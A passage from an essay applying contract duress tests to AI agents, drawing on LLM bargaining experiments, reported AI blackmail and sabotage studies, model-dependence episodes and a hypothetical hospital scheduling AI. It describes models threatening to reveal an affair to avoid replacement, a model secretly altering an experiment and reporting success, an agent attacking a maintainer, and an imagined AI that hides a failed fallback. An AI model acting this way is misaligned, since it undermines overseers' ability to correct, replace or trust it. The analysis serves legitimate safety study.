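A limit on the price does not remove all the unfairness. Suppose two suppliers promise the same goods at 100, and the cost then rises to 130 for both. One has kept enough money to pay the buyer's full loss of 100, so it has to deliver and lose 30. The other has almost nothing, can threaten to breach, and gets an enforceable price of 115. Both the credible-threat test and Elhauge's test favour the supplier that is less able to pay damages. The economists answer that the weaker supplier's customer is still better off with 85 than with 20.

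## Experiments on AI agents that hold power over another party

A court usually sees a hold-up once, years after it happened, and has to work out what each side would have done on other terms. Researchers can run the same bargain hundreds of times between AI agents (language models that act on someone's behalf), changing one term at a time. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic had earlier tested a cruder kind of power, in which a model knew a secret about the person who was about to replace it.

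### A sale in which the buyer names the price

In the game, a seller can adapt a piece of equipment, such as a water treatment unit for an aquarium, to suit one buyer. Adapting it costs $8,000, which the seller cannot recover, and raises the unit's value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, so together the two sides are $4,000 better off if the seller adapts it. Nobody else wants the unit. The contract cannot make the price depend on whether the seller adapts the unit, because the buyer can see this but a court could not verify it.

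Once the seller has spent the $8,000, the buyer can offer $1,000. The seller loses $7,000 if it accepts and $8,000 if it refuses, so it accepts. A seller that expects this will not adapt the unit, and the $4,000 is lost.

The researchers compared five sets of rules. Four came from *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), a laboratory experiment with 960 people that used the same numbers, in euros. Each percentage below is the share of pairs in which both sides took part and the seller adapted the unit.

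| What happens after the seller decides whether to adapt | Human pairs | AI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No contract: the buyer names a price, which the seller can accept or reject | 41.5% | 0% |
| The same, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common price that binds nobody | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price: the sale goes ahead at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Strict option: the buyer may buy at $15,000, and otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
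| Renegotiable option: the buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer its own price | 67.2% | 0% |

The strict option works because a buyer will pay $15,000 for a unit worth $22,000 but not for one worth $10,000, so the seller has to adapt to make the sale, and earns $7,000. In theory, the option is useless if the buyer can let it lapse and then offer $1,000. People still invested in 43 of 64 pairs. According to Yao and colleagues, Hoppe and Schmitz thought the contract price had given both sides a sense of what they were entitled to, even though the buyer did not have to pay it.

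The AI agents behaved as the theory predicts. They played 1,440 games across 96 business scenarios, with instructions to maximise their company's profit. Opus and Sol each sold to the other, and Sol also played against itself. Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the other 1,152. One Opus seller, offered the renegotiable option, reasoned that "the buyer gains more by declining the option and offering about 0".

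Because these sellers never adapted without the strict option, the games could not show how a buyer would treat a seller that had done so. The researchers therefore asked buyers separately, telling them that the seller had already paid for the work. No buyer offered more than $1,000 for the unit worth $22,000. In the half of the scenarios where the researchers had tripled all the values, the highest offer for a unit worth $66,000 was also $1,000.

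The models might have just repeated the textbook answer that a strict option protects investment. To check this, the researchers lowered the option price in some games until the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted unit. Adapting the unit then only added cost, and none of the 48 sellers did so. In another test, where the buyer made the investment, both models invested the most profitable amount when they could name the price and nothing when a pricing program named it. They seem to have responded to the payoffs rather than followed a simple rule about options.

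### Removing the instruction to seek profit

A model told to maximise profit will make low offers, so Yao and colleagues ran a second experiment of 1,152 games, half of them without that instruction. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, because the question might have prompted the calculation.

Investment did not change. Every seller still adapted under the strict option, and none did under the renegotiable option or without a contract. When asked about an adapted unit, buyers still offered $1,000 or less. The only visible difference was that Sol sellers declined to play in 6 of their 96 games without a contract, where they had almost nothing to gain.

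So the low offers did not depend on one sentence in the instructions. But the remaining text still made each model the sales or procurement agent of a company, listed every outcome in money, and said that the two sides would never meet again. Half the prompts also described the outcomes as profit. The results therefore do not show that the models would exploit a dependent party whatever the setting. The researchers think that reputation and repeated dealings could make a renegotiable contract useful again. The comparison with humans is also loose, because the people played in a laboratory with different instructions and incentives.

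### Why the $1,000 offer is not duress

A court would not call the $1,000 offer duress, because the buyer did not threaten to break a contract. When there was no contract, the buyer had never promised to buy. Under the renegotiable option, it had a right to buy at $15,000 but no duty to, so it could let that right lapse. The buyer therefore did not owe the seller $15,000 in either case. The customer in the earlier valve example, by contrast, had agreed to pay £150,000 and then threatened to cancel.

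The offer also falls outside the two kinds of lawful pressure that Lord Hodge recognised in the airline case. The buyer knows of no crime and is not trying to escape an existing claim. France's article 1143 comes closest to covering the offer, since it requires no threat and $1,000 is a very low price for something worth $22,000. But the seller accepted the rules before it spent anything, so it is hard to say that the buyer abused its position by using them.

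A seller in this game therefore has to rely on its contract terms, and only the strict option protected sellers. That protection may be hard to reproduce outside the experiment, because the rules prevented any sale after the option lapsed, whereas a real buyer and seller could sign a new contract the next day. For this reason, Yao and colleagues recommend the strict option only if the parties can commit not to renegotiate.

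The experiment shows that two leading models will readily exploit another party's dependence when told to seek profit. It is not evidence of how they would treat their overseers, because each buyer used the seller's weakness to benefit the company it represented, which is what a company might want from a purchasing agent. This is quite different from an agent using its own company's dependence to get something for itself.

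### Models that threatened to reveal a secret

Anthropic's 2025 tests put models in conflict with the people in charge of them. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to the internal emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers had left the model no real option except to accept the replacement or attempt blackmail. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

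Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. The model wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because it could not pursue its goal if it was shut down.

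The tests show that, in 2025, models from competing companies would threaten a person to stay in service when the models had a secret to use and no better option. The rates do not measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers said they had forced a choice between failure and harm, while a real workplace would usually offer other options, such as raising an objection.

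### Tests of newer models

*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the same test. Anthropic now thinks earlier models did so because their safety training consisted mostly of conversations and taught them little about how to behave when they could act through tools such as email. On this account, the models fell back in an unfamiliar situation on what they had learned from general text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

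Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced its average rate of misconduct across the blackmail test and two others only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

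Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can make the test result less informative, because the model may learn to pass that test and little else. Anthropic used such scenarios for only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in less familiar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The later models had blackmail rates of zero without this training, so their results are better evidence of a general improvement.

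A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. In runs where Claude had neither resorted to blackmail nor mentioned a test, the translations still contained remarks such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic warns that these translations can be wrong, but an experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. When researchers suppressed the internal signs that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Recognising the test therefore explains part of the improvement, but Sonnet 4.5 still refrained about 93 per cent of the time.

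Models from other developers have improved too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a replication in which models from several companies mostly refused to blackmail anyone, or ran out of space while apparently refusing. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios for models from six developers and found other kinds of misconduct. In one, a fictional AI company ordered an experiment that the model had already objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it made the training run do nothing, reported success, and admitted the change only when questioned directly. The researchers were searching for failures, so these figures do not show how common such sabotage is. The model changed the experiment without asking anyone to agree to anything, so duress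 law would have no agreement to cancel.

At least one AI agent has tried to pressure a real person. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. It had no formal power over him and knew no secret about him, and it attacked without waiting to see whether a threat would work.

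### How the blackmail compares with the English cases

The model in Anthropic's test threatened to reveal something true to get what it wanted. The nearest category in English law is the use of a guilty secret to obtain an agreement, as in an 1866 case in which a father took on his son's debts after a bank discovered the son's forgeries.

However, the English cases concerned crimes, and an affair is not a crime, so a court would have to extend the category slightly. Lord Burrows's comparison with criminal blackmail suggests that a court might do so. The model also had a weaker excuse than the bank, because the bank had lent money on the forged notes, whereas the model had no right to remain in service.

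Cancelling an agreement would also matter less here than it did for the father, who needed a court to release him from a signed document. If the engineer had given in and called off the replacement, his company could have ordered it again as soon as it learned of the threat. The main danger is that the engineer would keep quiet to protect himself, and the company would never find out why the model was still running.

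Above all, the company did not depend on the model and was ready to replace it. The pressure came entirely from one man's fear of exposure, and any employee who had read the same emails could have made the same threat. The tests are therefore better evidence of how models behave when they face replacement than of what happens when overseers cannot do without an AI.

### Using leverage and acquiring it

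In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the power that the agent used. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to influence other AI agents, for example to get a reviewer to approve work that broke the rules. Every model they tested changed some decisions. Deception worked best, and coercion had the smallest and least consistent effect.

For the coercion tests, the researchers gave the agents tools for putting pressure on the reviewer, such as a way to file complaints about it. They point out that this measures whether an agent can recognise and use leverage it already has. They did not test whether an agent could obtain such leverage for itself. The same limit applies to the experiments by Yao and colleagues, whose rules let the buyer name the price, and by Anthropic, whose researchers wrote the emails about the affair.

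One of the 2026 scenarios comes a little closer. Lynch and colleagues mention a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. The model had to search for the damaging material, but it was helping a user, and the file was part of the scenario.

The distinction matters legally because judges are much more willing to find duress when the party applying the pressure made the other side vulnerable, as Ting and the owners of the *Cenk K* did. An AI agent would do something similar if it persuaded its overseers to give up their alternatives and later used their dependence to resist a correction. An experiment on this would have to last long enough for people to rely on the agent, and the researchers would need to record what the agent told those people about keeping a replacement ready.

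## People and governments that relied on an AI model

People have relied on particular AI models for long enough that losing one caused trouble. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model that some ChatGPT users badly wanted to keep. In February 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, although the military still used it for classified work.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

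OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default instead and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

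The return lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but that is a lot of people in a service as large as ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

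*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined what the protesters said they would lose, using 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts wrote on X during nine days in August 2025. About 13 per cent described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27 per cent described an attachment to it as a companion. One person with a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". These figures come from posts by a few hundred protesters, so they do not measure how many users depended on the model.

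Substitutes existed from the first day, including GPT-5 and other companies' models. But in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of 61,846 posts from the same movement, Wu (2026) argues that another model is not necessarily a viable alternative if people cannot carry over their established ways of working. OpenAI accepted part of this argument, saying that some customers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming and that their feedback had shaped the next two versions of GPT-5.

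Nobody published an estimate of how long a switch would take. Someone with a set of carefully tuned prompts might need a few weeks, but a person attached to GPT-4o might never accept another model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface for building software on its models. But Wu records that four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version based on the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left there dated from November 2024.

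The users who depended on GPT-4o demanded that OpenAI restore it, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to paying customers. OpenAI did not need GPT-4o, since it had a newer model ready. It kept full control of GPT-4o throughout and retired it when it judged that few people would object.

### The US government's dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through the software company Palantir, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025, the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, used versions made for national security work. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

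Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the case. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon was discussing a new deployment of Claude and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance by AI. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

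On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it and designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump wrote of its technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it," and ordered every federal agency to stop using it at once. But he gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time.

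Some agencies could stop using Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order to stop using Claude, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

The military took much longer. On 5 March, its chief information officer gave it 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In June, it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the military expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's products by October.

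The Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", as Hegseth had told Anthropic. But each new Claude model had to pass security tests and independent evaluations before operational use, and a replacement presumably had to do the same. Anthropic's clearance for classified projects had taken 18 months. On the timetable reported in September, moving the classified work would take about seven months, even with a presidential order, although the lawsuits may have affected the pace.

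### The court rulings so far

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two supply chain laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company provisionally in March, and then on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI and denied it a fair process. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

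The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security tasks. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November.

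The two courts disagreed partly about what Anthropic could do to a model it had already delivered. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not alter the model, shut it down or see how the military was using it. Judge Katsas's concern makes more sense for future models, because Anthropic would train those too. The Pentagon could test each one before using it, but tests may not reveal everything a developer has put into a model.

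### A dependent party that applied the pressure

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic even though it needed Claude for several more months. Its dependence on the model did not weaken its other powers. It could damage Anthropic's business with other defence contractors and invoke laws that no private customer can. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Loral, the radar maker that could not find other gears in time, had no comparable way to hurt its supplier.

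On the government's side, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military and wrote that its soldiers would never be "held hostage" by technology companies. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues more calmly that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical AI keeps control over its lawful military uses.

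This is a reasonable worry about any supplier that a customer cannot replace quickly. On Judge Lin's account, though, Anthropic did little to exploit its position. It was defending two limits that had always applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude, and it offered to help if the Pentagon left. Its main source of power was its ability to refuse to supply Claude on the new terms.

Hegseth's threat to compel supply is evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude, since a customer with an equally good substitute has little reason to force a sale. The government's interest in Anthropic's models continued after the ban. Judge Lin notes that news reports in April described the National Security Agency and NASA as starting to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

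Anthropic never gave in to the threats, so there was no agreement that a court could cancel for duress. The lawsuits were about the penalties that followed.

### No sign that either model planned it

Neither episode is evidence that an AI planned to make itself indispensable. Officials chose Claude, approved it and connected it to their systems. Apart from the argument over restrictions, Anthropic received only positive feedback about its performance. A delivered model also stayed the same until someone replaced it.

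GPT-4o contributed to users' reliance on it, because many were attached to its warm manner. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that made the model too flattering, and it later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional sensitivity can influence its users to oppose its retirement.

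That can happen without any aim on the model's part. A company trains a model that people enjoy talking to, and some of those people protest when it disappears. Evidence of a plan would be, for example, a model discouraging users from keeping a backup only when it expected to be replaced. Lai and Wu studied users' posts rather than the model's conversations or reasoning, so they could not have detected such a pattern.

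### How reliance deepens without a plan

Oliver Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?* lists dependence as one of six properties that can make a system hard to shut down. The others include speed, redundancy and the ability to fight back. He compares a system with this dependence to a bank that is too big to fail. Other valuable things come to rely on the system, so removing it damages them, and the people who care about them have a reason to resist.

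Sourbut treats dependence on an AI as a separate issue from whether the AI wants to avoid shutdown. He expects dependence to cause the earliest difficulties, and thinks emotional attachment may matter as much as economic need. The GPT-4o protests fit this well, as attachment came up about twice as often as work in the posts Lai studied. Sourbut also points out that developers competing for customers have an incentive to encourage dependence. Developers may therefore intend a good deal of reliance for ordinary commercial reasons, without meaning to make the system impossible to remove.

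Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation that relies on an AI system may keep the legal authority and physical access needed to switch the system off, but find it harder and harder to do so because it has no workable alternative. As people hand over more tasks, they can also lose the knowledge they would need to take them back. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

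Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to put the loss of skill into numbers. Their model has three assumptions: learning requires some existing skill, learning requires practice, and people forget what they do not use. Skill, H, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D, both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

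The first part is learning, which happens only on the work that people still do themselves. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε, set at 0.01, allows people to relearn a skill from almost nothing. If people stopped delegating, a population with a skill of 0.5 would learn about 13 times as fast as one whose skill had fallen to 0.01.

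In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI is better than the people, and when others are delegating too. People who delegate more practise less and become worse at the work, which increases the AI's advantage and leads them to delegate still more. The AI appears in this model only as a fixed level of ability, K, and has no goals. In the simulations, people's average skill stays above 0.8 while K is below 0.8, but drops to about 0.16 when K reaches 0.9.

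A more reliable AI also harms people's skills more. With K at 0.9, average skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure forces people to practise. A system could therefore become hard to remove just because it works well.

The evidence for the model is limited. Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting from studies such as one in which experienced doctors, after 12 weeks of using AI, found 21 per cent fewer precancerous growths when working without it. They fitted each rate to a single measured decline, so the fit cannot test whether the equations are right. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but those scores may have fallen for many other reasons. They describe the sudden collapse near K = 0.85 as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

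One objection is that people who delegate one task can become better at another. When Park and colleagues added a second skill, this helped only while the AI was good at just one of the two.

### Fallbacks and rehearsed transitions

Regular practice without AI slows the decline in this model. If people do 20 per cent of their tasks unaided, average skill rises from 0.159 to 0.305 when K is 0.9. Park and colleagues accurately report this as preserving 92 per cent more skill, but 0.305 is still less than a third of full skill. The average passes 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, only when people do 40 per cent of their tasks unaided. These numbers are too uncertain to base a policy on, but they suggest that an occasional day without AI may not be enough.

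Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who retain their expertise, and tested transition procedures. A problem that disables the main system must not also disable the fallback. For example, two models from different companies may both fail if they run in the same data centre.

A right to stop using an AI system is weak evidence that an organisation can do without it. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, imagines a hospital whose oversight committee can suspend an AI system but has no safe way to run the service without it. In a second imagined hospital, switching would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. Tran would give more weight to a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and experienced staff than to a list of other suppliers or a termination clause. He accepts that these precautions cost money and can make an organisation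 less efficient in the short term.

Suppliers can make it easier for customers to move to a new model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets organisations keep using some older models for a limited time while they adapt their work. Customers can test the new model against the old one during that time, but the supplier decides when access ends.

The right fallback also depends on what the overseers may need to remove. The Pentagon's move to OpenAI, Google and xAI would reduce its dependence on Anthropic but not on AI. That is enough if the problem lies with a single company or model, but if the replacements have the same fault, the overseers will need people who can still do the work.

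## The duress tests applied to an AI its overseers cannot replace

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI to schedule appointments, operating theatres, beds and staff. The managers who oversee it find that it books check-ups for kidney patients too late. Retraining would fix this but put the AI out of service for three weeks. Nobody at the hospitals can do the scheduling by hand any more, and a replacement would take nine months to install. The managers postpone the retraining for a year.

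Whether they should treat that decision as settled depends on what led them to it. The example has four versions:

- **A.** The AI did its work well, and the managers closed their old scheduling program to save money. The AI asks for nothing, and the managers work out for themselves that they cannot stop it.
- **B.** The managers closed the old program, as in A, but they ask the AI what a stop would cost. It truthfully answers that 600 operations would be late.
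- **C.** The managers closed the old program, and the AI says that its scheduling will get worse unless they postpone the retraining. It could easily keep up its usual standard.
- **D.** The managers kept the old program as a fallback, and the AI had to copy new bookings into it every night. In March it stopped copying them, but it kept reporting that the fallback was ready. When the managers try to switch over in September, the old program no longer works. The AI demands nothing.

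Judges developed the duress tests for people and companies, so applying them to an AI is an argument by analogy, not a prediction of what a court would decide. For now, we can treat the AI as a party to a contract with the hospital group. The contract requires it to schedule as well as it can, maintain any fallback in its care and accept correction.

### Dependence without a threat

In version A, the AI has only done good work, which is not duress under any of the tests. The Restatement requires an improper threat, English law requires illegitimate pressure, and *NAV Canada* requires pressure from the party that benefits. France's article 1143 can apply without a threat, but only if one party abuses the other's dependence, and the AI does not abuse its overseers' dependence by doing its job well. The contrived-threat test is not met because the AI has made no threat.

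This is fair to the AI's supplier, since a rule against reliance would penalise good work. But the managers are no freer, because they would lose as many operations by stopping the AI in version A as in the other three.

In version B, the AI tells the managers that a stop would delay 600 operations. It is describing a consequence of the managers' own decision, not threatening to do something if it doesn't get its way. Elhauge would presumably call this an uncontrived warning at most, because a stop would delay the operations whether or not the AI mentioned them. He allows such warnings because silence would leave both sides worse off, and the managers would certainly be worse off if they stopped the AI without knowing about the operations.

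*NAV Canada* is harder to distinguish, because Justice Robertson found a threat in a letter that mentioned only a budget. But Nav Canada itself was going to withhold the equipment, and it had set the airport a deadline. The AI in version B only answers a question and withholds nothing. Its answer would look more like pressure if it repeated the figure whenever someone mentioned retraining, or if it left out that other hospitals could take half the patients.

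The managers may also have no other way to get the figure, because an AI that does all the scheduling is the best source of information on what its absence would cost. Its answer is true in the example, but real managers could not be sure of that. In the cases on unconscionable bargains that the UK Supreme Court reviewed, the weaker party often had no independent advice. Managers who rely on an AI for the facts about its own replacement are in a similarly weak position.

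### A threat to work less well

Version C resembles Austin's threat to stop delivering gears. The AI owes its best work and says it will do less unless the managers give up something they are entitled to. Under the Restatement, this threat breaches the duty of good faith in an existing contract, so a court would not need to consider whether a year's delay was fair. In England, a threat to break a contract is the usual example of illegitimate pressure. The managers had no reasonable alternative, so they could cancel the postponement.

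The managers would probably succeed in New Brunswick and France too. Under *NAV Canada*, they should win if they protested or objected soon afterwards, because the AI applied pressure and gave nothing new in return. Article 1143 would probably help them because the AI used their dependence to gain a year without correction in exchange for work it already owed. A French court might struggle to value that year, but the exchange looks very one-sided.

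The two tests from *Times Travel* concern lawful pressure, so they aren't needed for a threatened breach of contract. They would matter if the contract required less of the AI. Suppose the contract requires it to keep the operating theatres in use for 80 per cent of the working day, and it has been achieving 92 per cent. It could drop to 80 per cent without breaking the contract, much as PIA could cut Times Travel's tickets from 300 to 60.

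Lord Hodge would probably let the postponement stand, because the AI did nothing like the forgery in *Borrelli*. Lord Burrows would consider whether the demand was justified. The managers would be giving up their right to retrain the AI, as Times Travel gave up its commission. If the AI had no genuine ground for denying that right, its demand would be in bad faith.

Lord Burrows would also require the AI to have deliberately made the managers more vulnerable. A remark about working at 80 per cent might not do that, but actually working at 80 per cent for a week before the demand would resemble PIA's cut in the ticket allocation. His test was designed for legal claims, so a judge would have to extend it a little to cover a right to retrain. The judge would also need evidence of what the AI "genuinely believed". Investigators can often read an AI's written reasoning, which is more than most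 courts have in a dispute between companies, but that reasoning may not show the AI's real reasons for acting.

The contrived-threat test applies whether or not working less well would break the contract. It treats the threat as coercive if the AI would have kept working as well had it been unable to make the threat. In version C the AI could easily have kept up its standard, and it mentioned a decline only to stop the retraining. The threat would still be coercive if the AI had calculated that retraining would harm patients. Elhauge does not accept a benign purpose as an excuse, because people who receive a threat have a right to make their own choices.

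Overseers can investigate this better than a court can, because they can run experiments. A court cannot rerun the summer of 1966 to see whether Austin would have stopped making gears if it had been unable to ask for more money. But engineers can tell several copies of the AI about the retraining, allow only some of them to contact the managers, and compare their work. If the work declines only among the copies that can contact the managers, the threat was contrived. Some models recognise when researchers are testing them, so a good result would not be conclusive.

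The test gives an odd result if every copy of the AI works less well. The AI would then have let its work get worse regardless of what anyone could say about it, so its statement would be a warning, and by Elhauge's reasoning that would favour keeping the deal. Yet an AI that quietly works less well when it expects retraining may be more dangerous than one that tries to bargain. The test is meant to show whether enforcing a deal benefits both sides, and it is a poor guide to whether an AI is safe to use.

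The results also change if the decline is unavoidable. Suppose preparing for the retraining takes up a third of the AI's computing time, so its scheduling is bound to get worse. Its warning is then truthful, and its position under the Restatement would be much like that of the contractor who hits rock. *NAV Canada* is less favourable to the AI, because Robertson rejected good faith as a defence.

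### A hidden lapse in the fallback

The AI in version D neglected the fallback and deceived the managers for six months, but most of the tests do not apply. The Restatement's rule on duress and the contrived-threat test both require a threat, and the AI made none. Lord Hodge and Lord Burrows both require a demand that the other side give something up. *NAV Canada* covers a change that results from pressure, but the managers changed the date on their own.

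Article 1143 comes closest to covering such an AI. In the 2026 case about the Corsican lease, the French judges did not require any positive act of threat or pressure. Suppose the managers find that the fallback has failed and renew the AI's contract for a year because they have no choice. They depend on the AI, which abused that dependence by creating and hiding it. But if the renewal is at the normal price, the advantage may not be excessive. If they sign nothing and leave the AI running, there is no contract for a court to annul.

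Other rules cover part of the problem. The AI broke its contract when it stopped copying the bookings. Its false reports were misrepresentations, which can be a separate reason to cancel an agreement. A human supplier might also have to pay damages, but an AI has no money, so any compensation would have to come from the company behind it.

The result is very different if the AI later makes a demand. Suppose it never promised to build a new fallback, but offers to build one within a month if the managers postpone the retraining for a year and drop their inquiry into the lapse. This is close to *The Cenk K*. The shipowners had no binding agreement to supply the *Agia*, but they had broken their contract, gone back on their assurances of a substitute ship and full compensation, and waited until the charterers had no choice. The demand to end an inquiry also resembles what James Ting obtained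 from the liquidators.

Lord Hodge would probably find duress here, because the AI used deception to manoeuvre the managers into giving up a claim. Lord Burrows would too, provided the AI had no genuine defence. The Restatement also supports a finding of duress, because the AI's earlier deceit made its refusal to help much more effective and the terms are unfair.

The contrived-threat test may not cover even this version. A working fallback would let the managers stop the AI, so an AI trying to avoid retraining might have refused to build one even if it could not bargain over the refusal. The refusal would then be uncontrived. Elhauge does treat a threat as contrived when someone has prepared for it with steps that would otherwise make no sense, such as taking on debt. But neglecting the fallback protects the AI even if it never makes a threat, so it might have neglected the fallback anyway.

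In the table, "yes" means that the managers could cancel the postponement, or any contract that they signed because of their dependence.

| Test | A: good work, no request | B: truthful answer | C: threat to work less well | D: hidden lapse, no demand | D with a later demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the terms are unfair |
| *Times Travel*, Lord Hodge | No | No | Yes if the AI owes its best work, otherwise probably not | No | Probably |
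| *Times Travel*, Lord Burrows | No | No | Yes if the AI owes its best work, otherwise only if it made the managers more vulnerable in bad faith | No | Probably |
| *NAV Canada* | No | No | Yes, if the managers protest or object promptly | No | Yes, if they protest or object promptly |
| Article 1143 | No | No | Probably | Possibly, if they sign a new contract | Probably |
| Contrived-threat test | No | No | Yes | No | Only if the AI would otherwise have helped |

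### Why the missing demand matters more with an AI

A supplier that makes its customer dependent usually gains little until it asks for something. Austin made no extra money from Loral's lack of other suppliers until it demanded a higher price. Courts can therefore wait for a demand without missing much. But an AI that would pursue its goals better without retraining gets what it needs as soon as its managers see how much they would lose by stopping it. Ting was in a similar position, because he could have ended the investigation by waiting two more days.

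A demand is also useful evidence. Without one, versions A and D look the same to the managers at first. The AI works well, nobody has threatened anything, and 600 operations would not happen on time if the AI were stopped. The versions differ in how the hospitals lost their fallback. If the managers never try to use the old program, they may not find out that it has failed, and may go on thinking they could stop the AI whenever they liked.

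Dropping the requirement of a demand would not help on its own, since the AI demands nothing in version A either. In version D, the managers complain that the AI deceived them about the fallback. A test that covered this would need to consider how the dependence arose, as judges did in *Borrelli* and *The Cenk K*, even when nobody had yet used that dependence to obtain an agreement.

### A condition that applies without a demand

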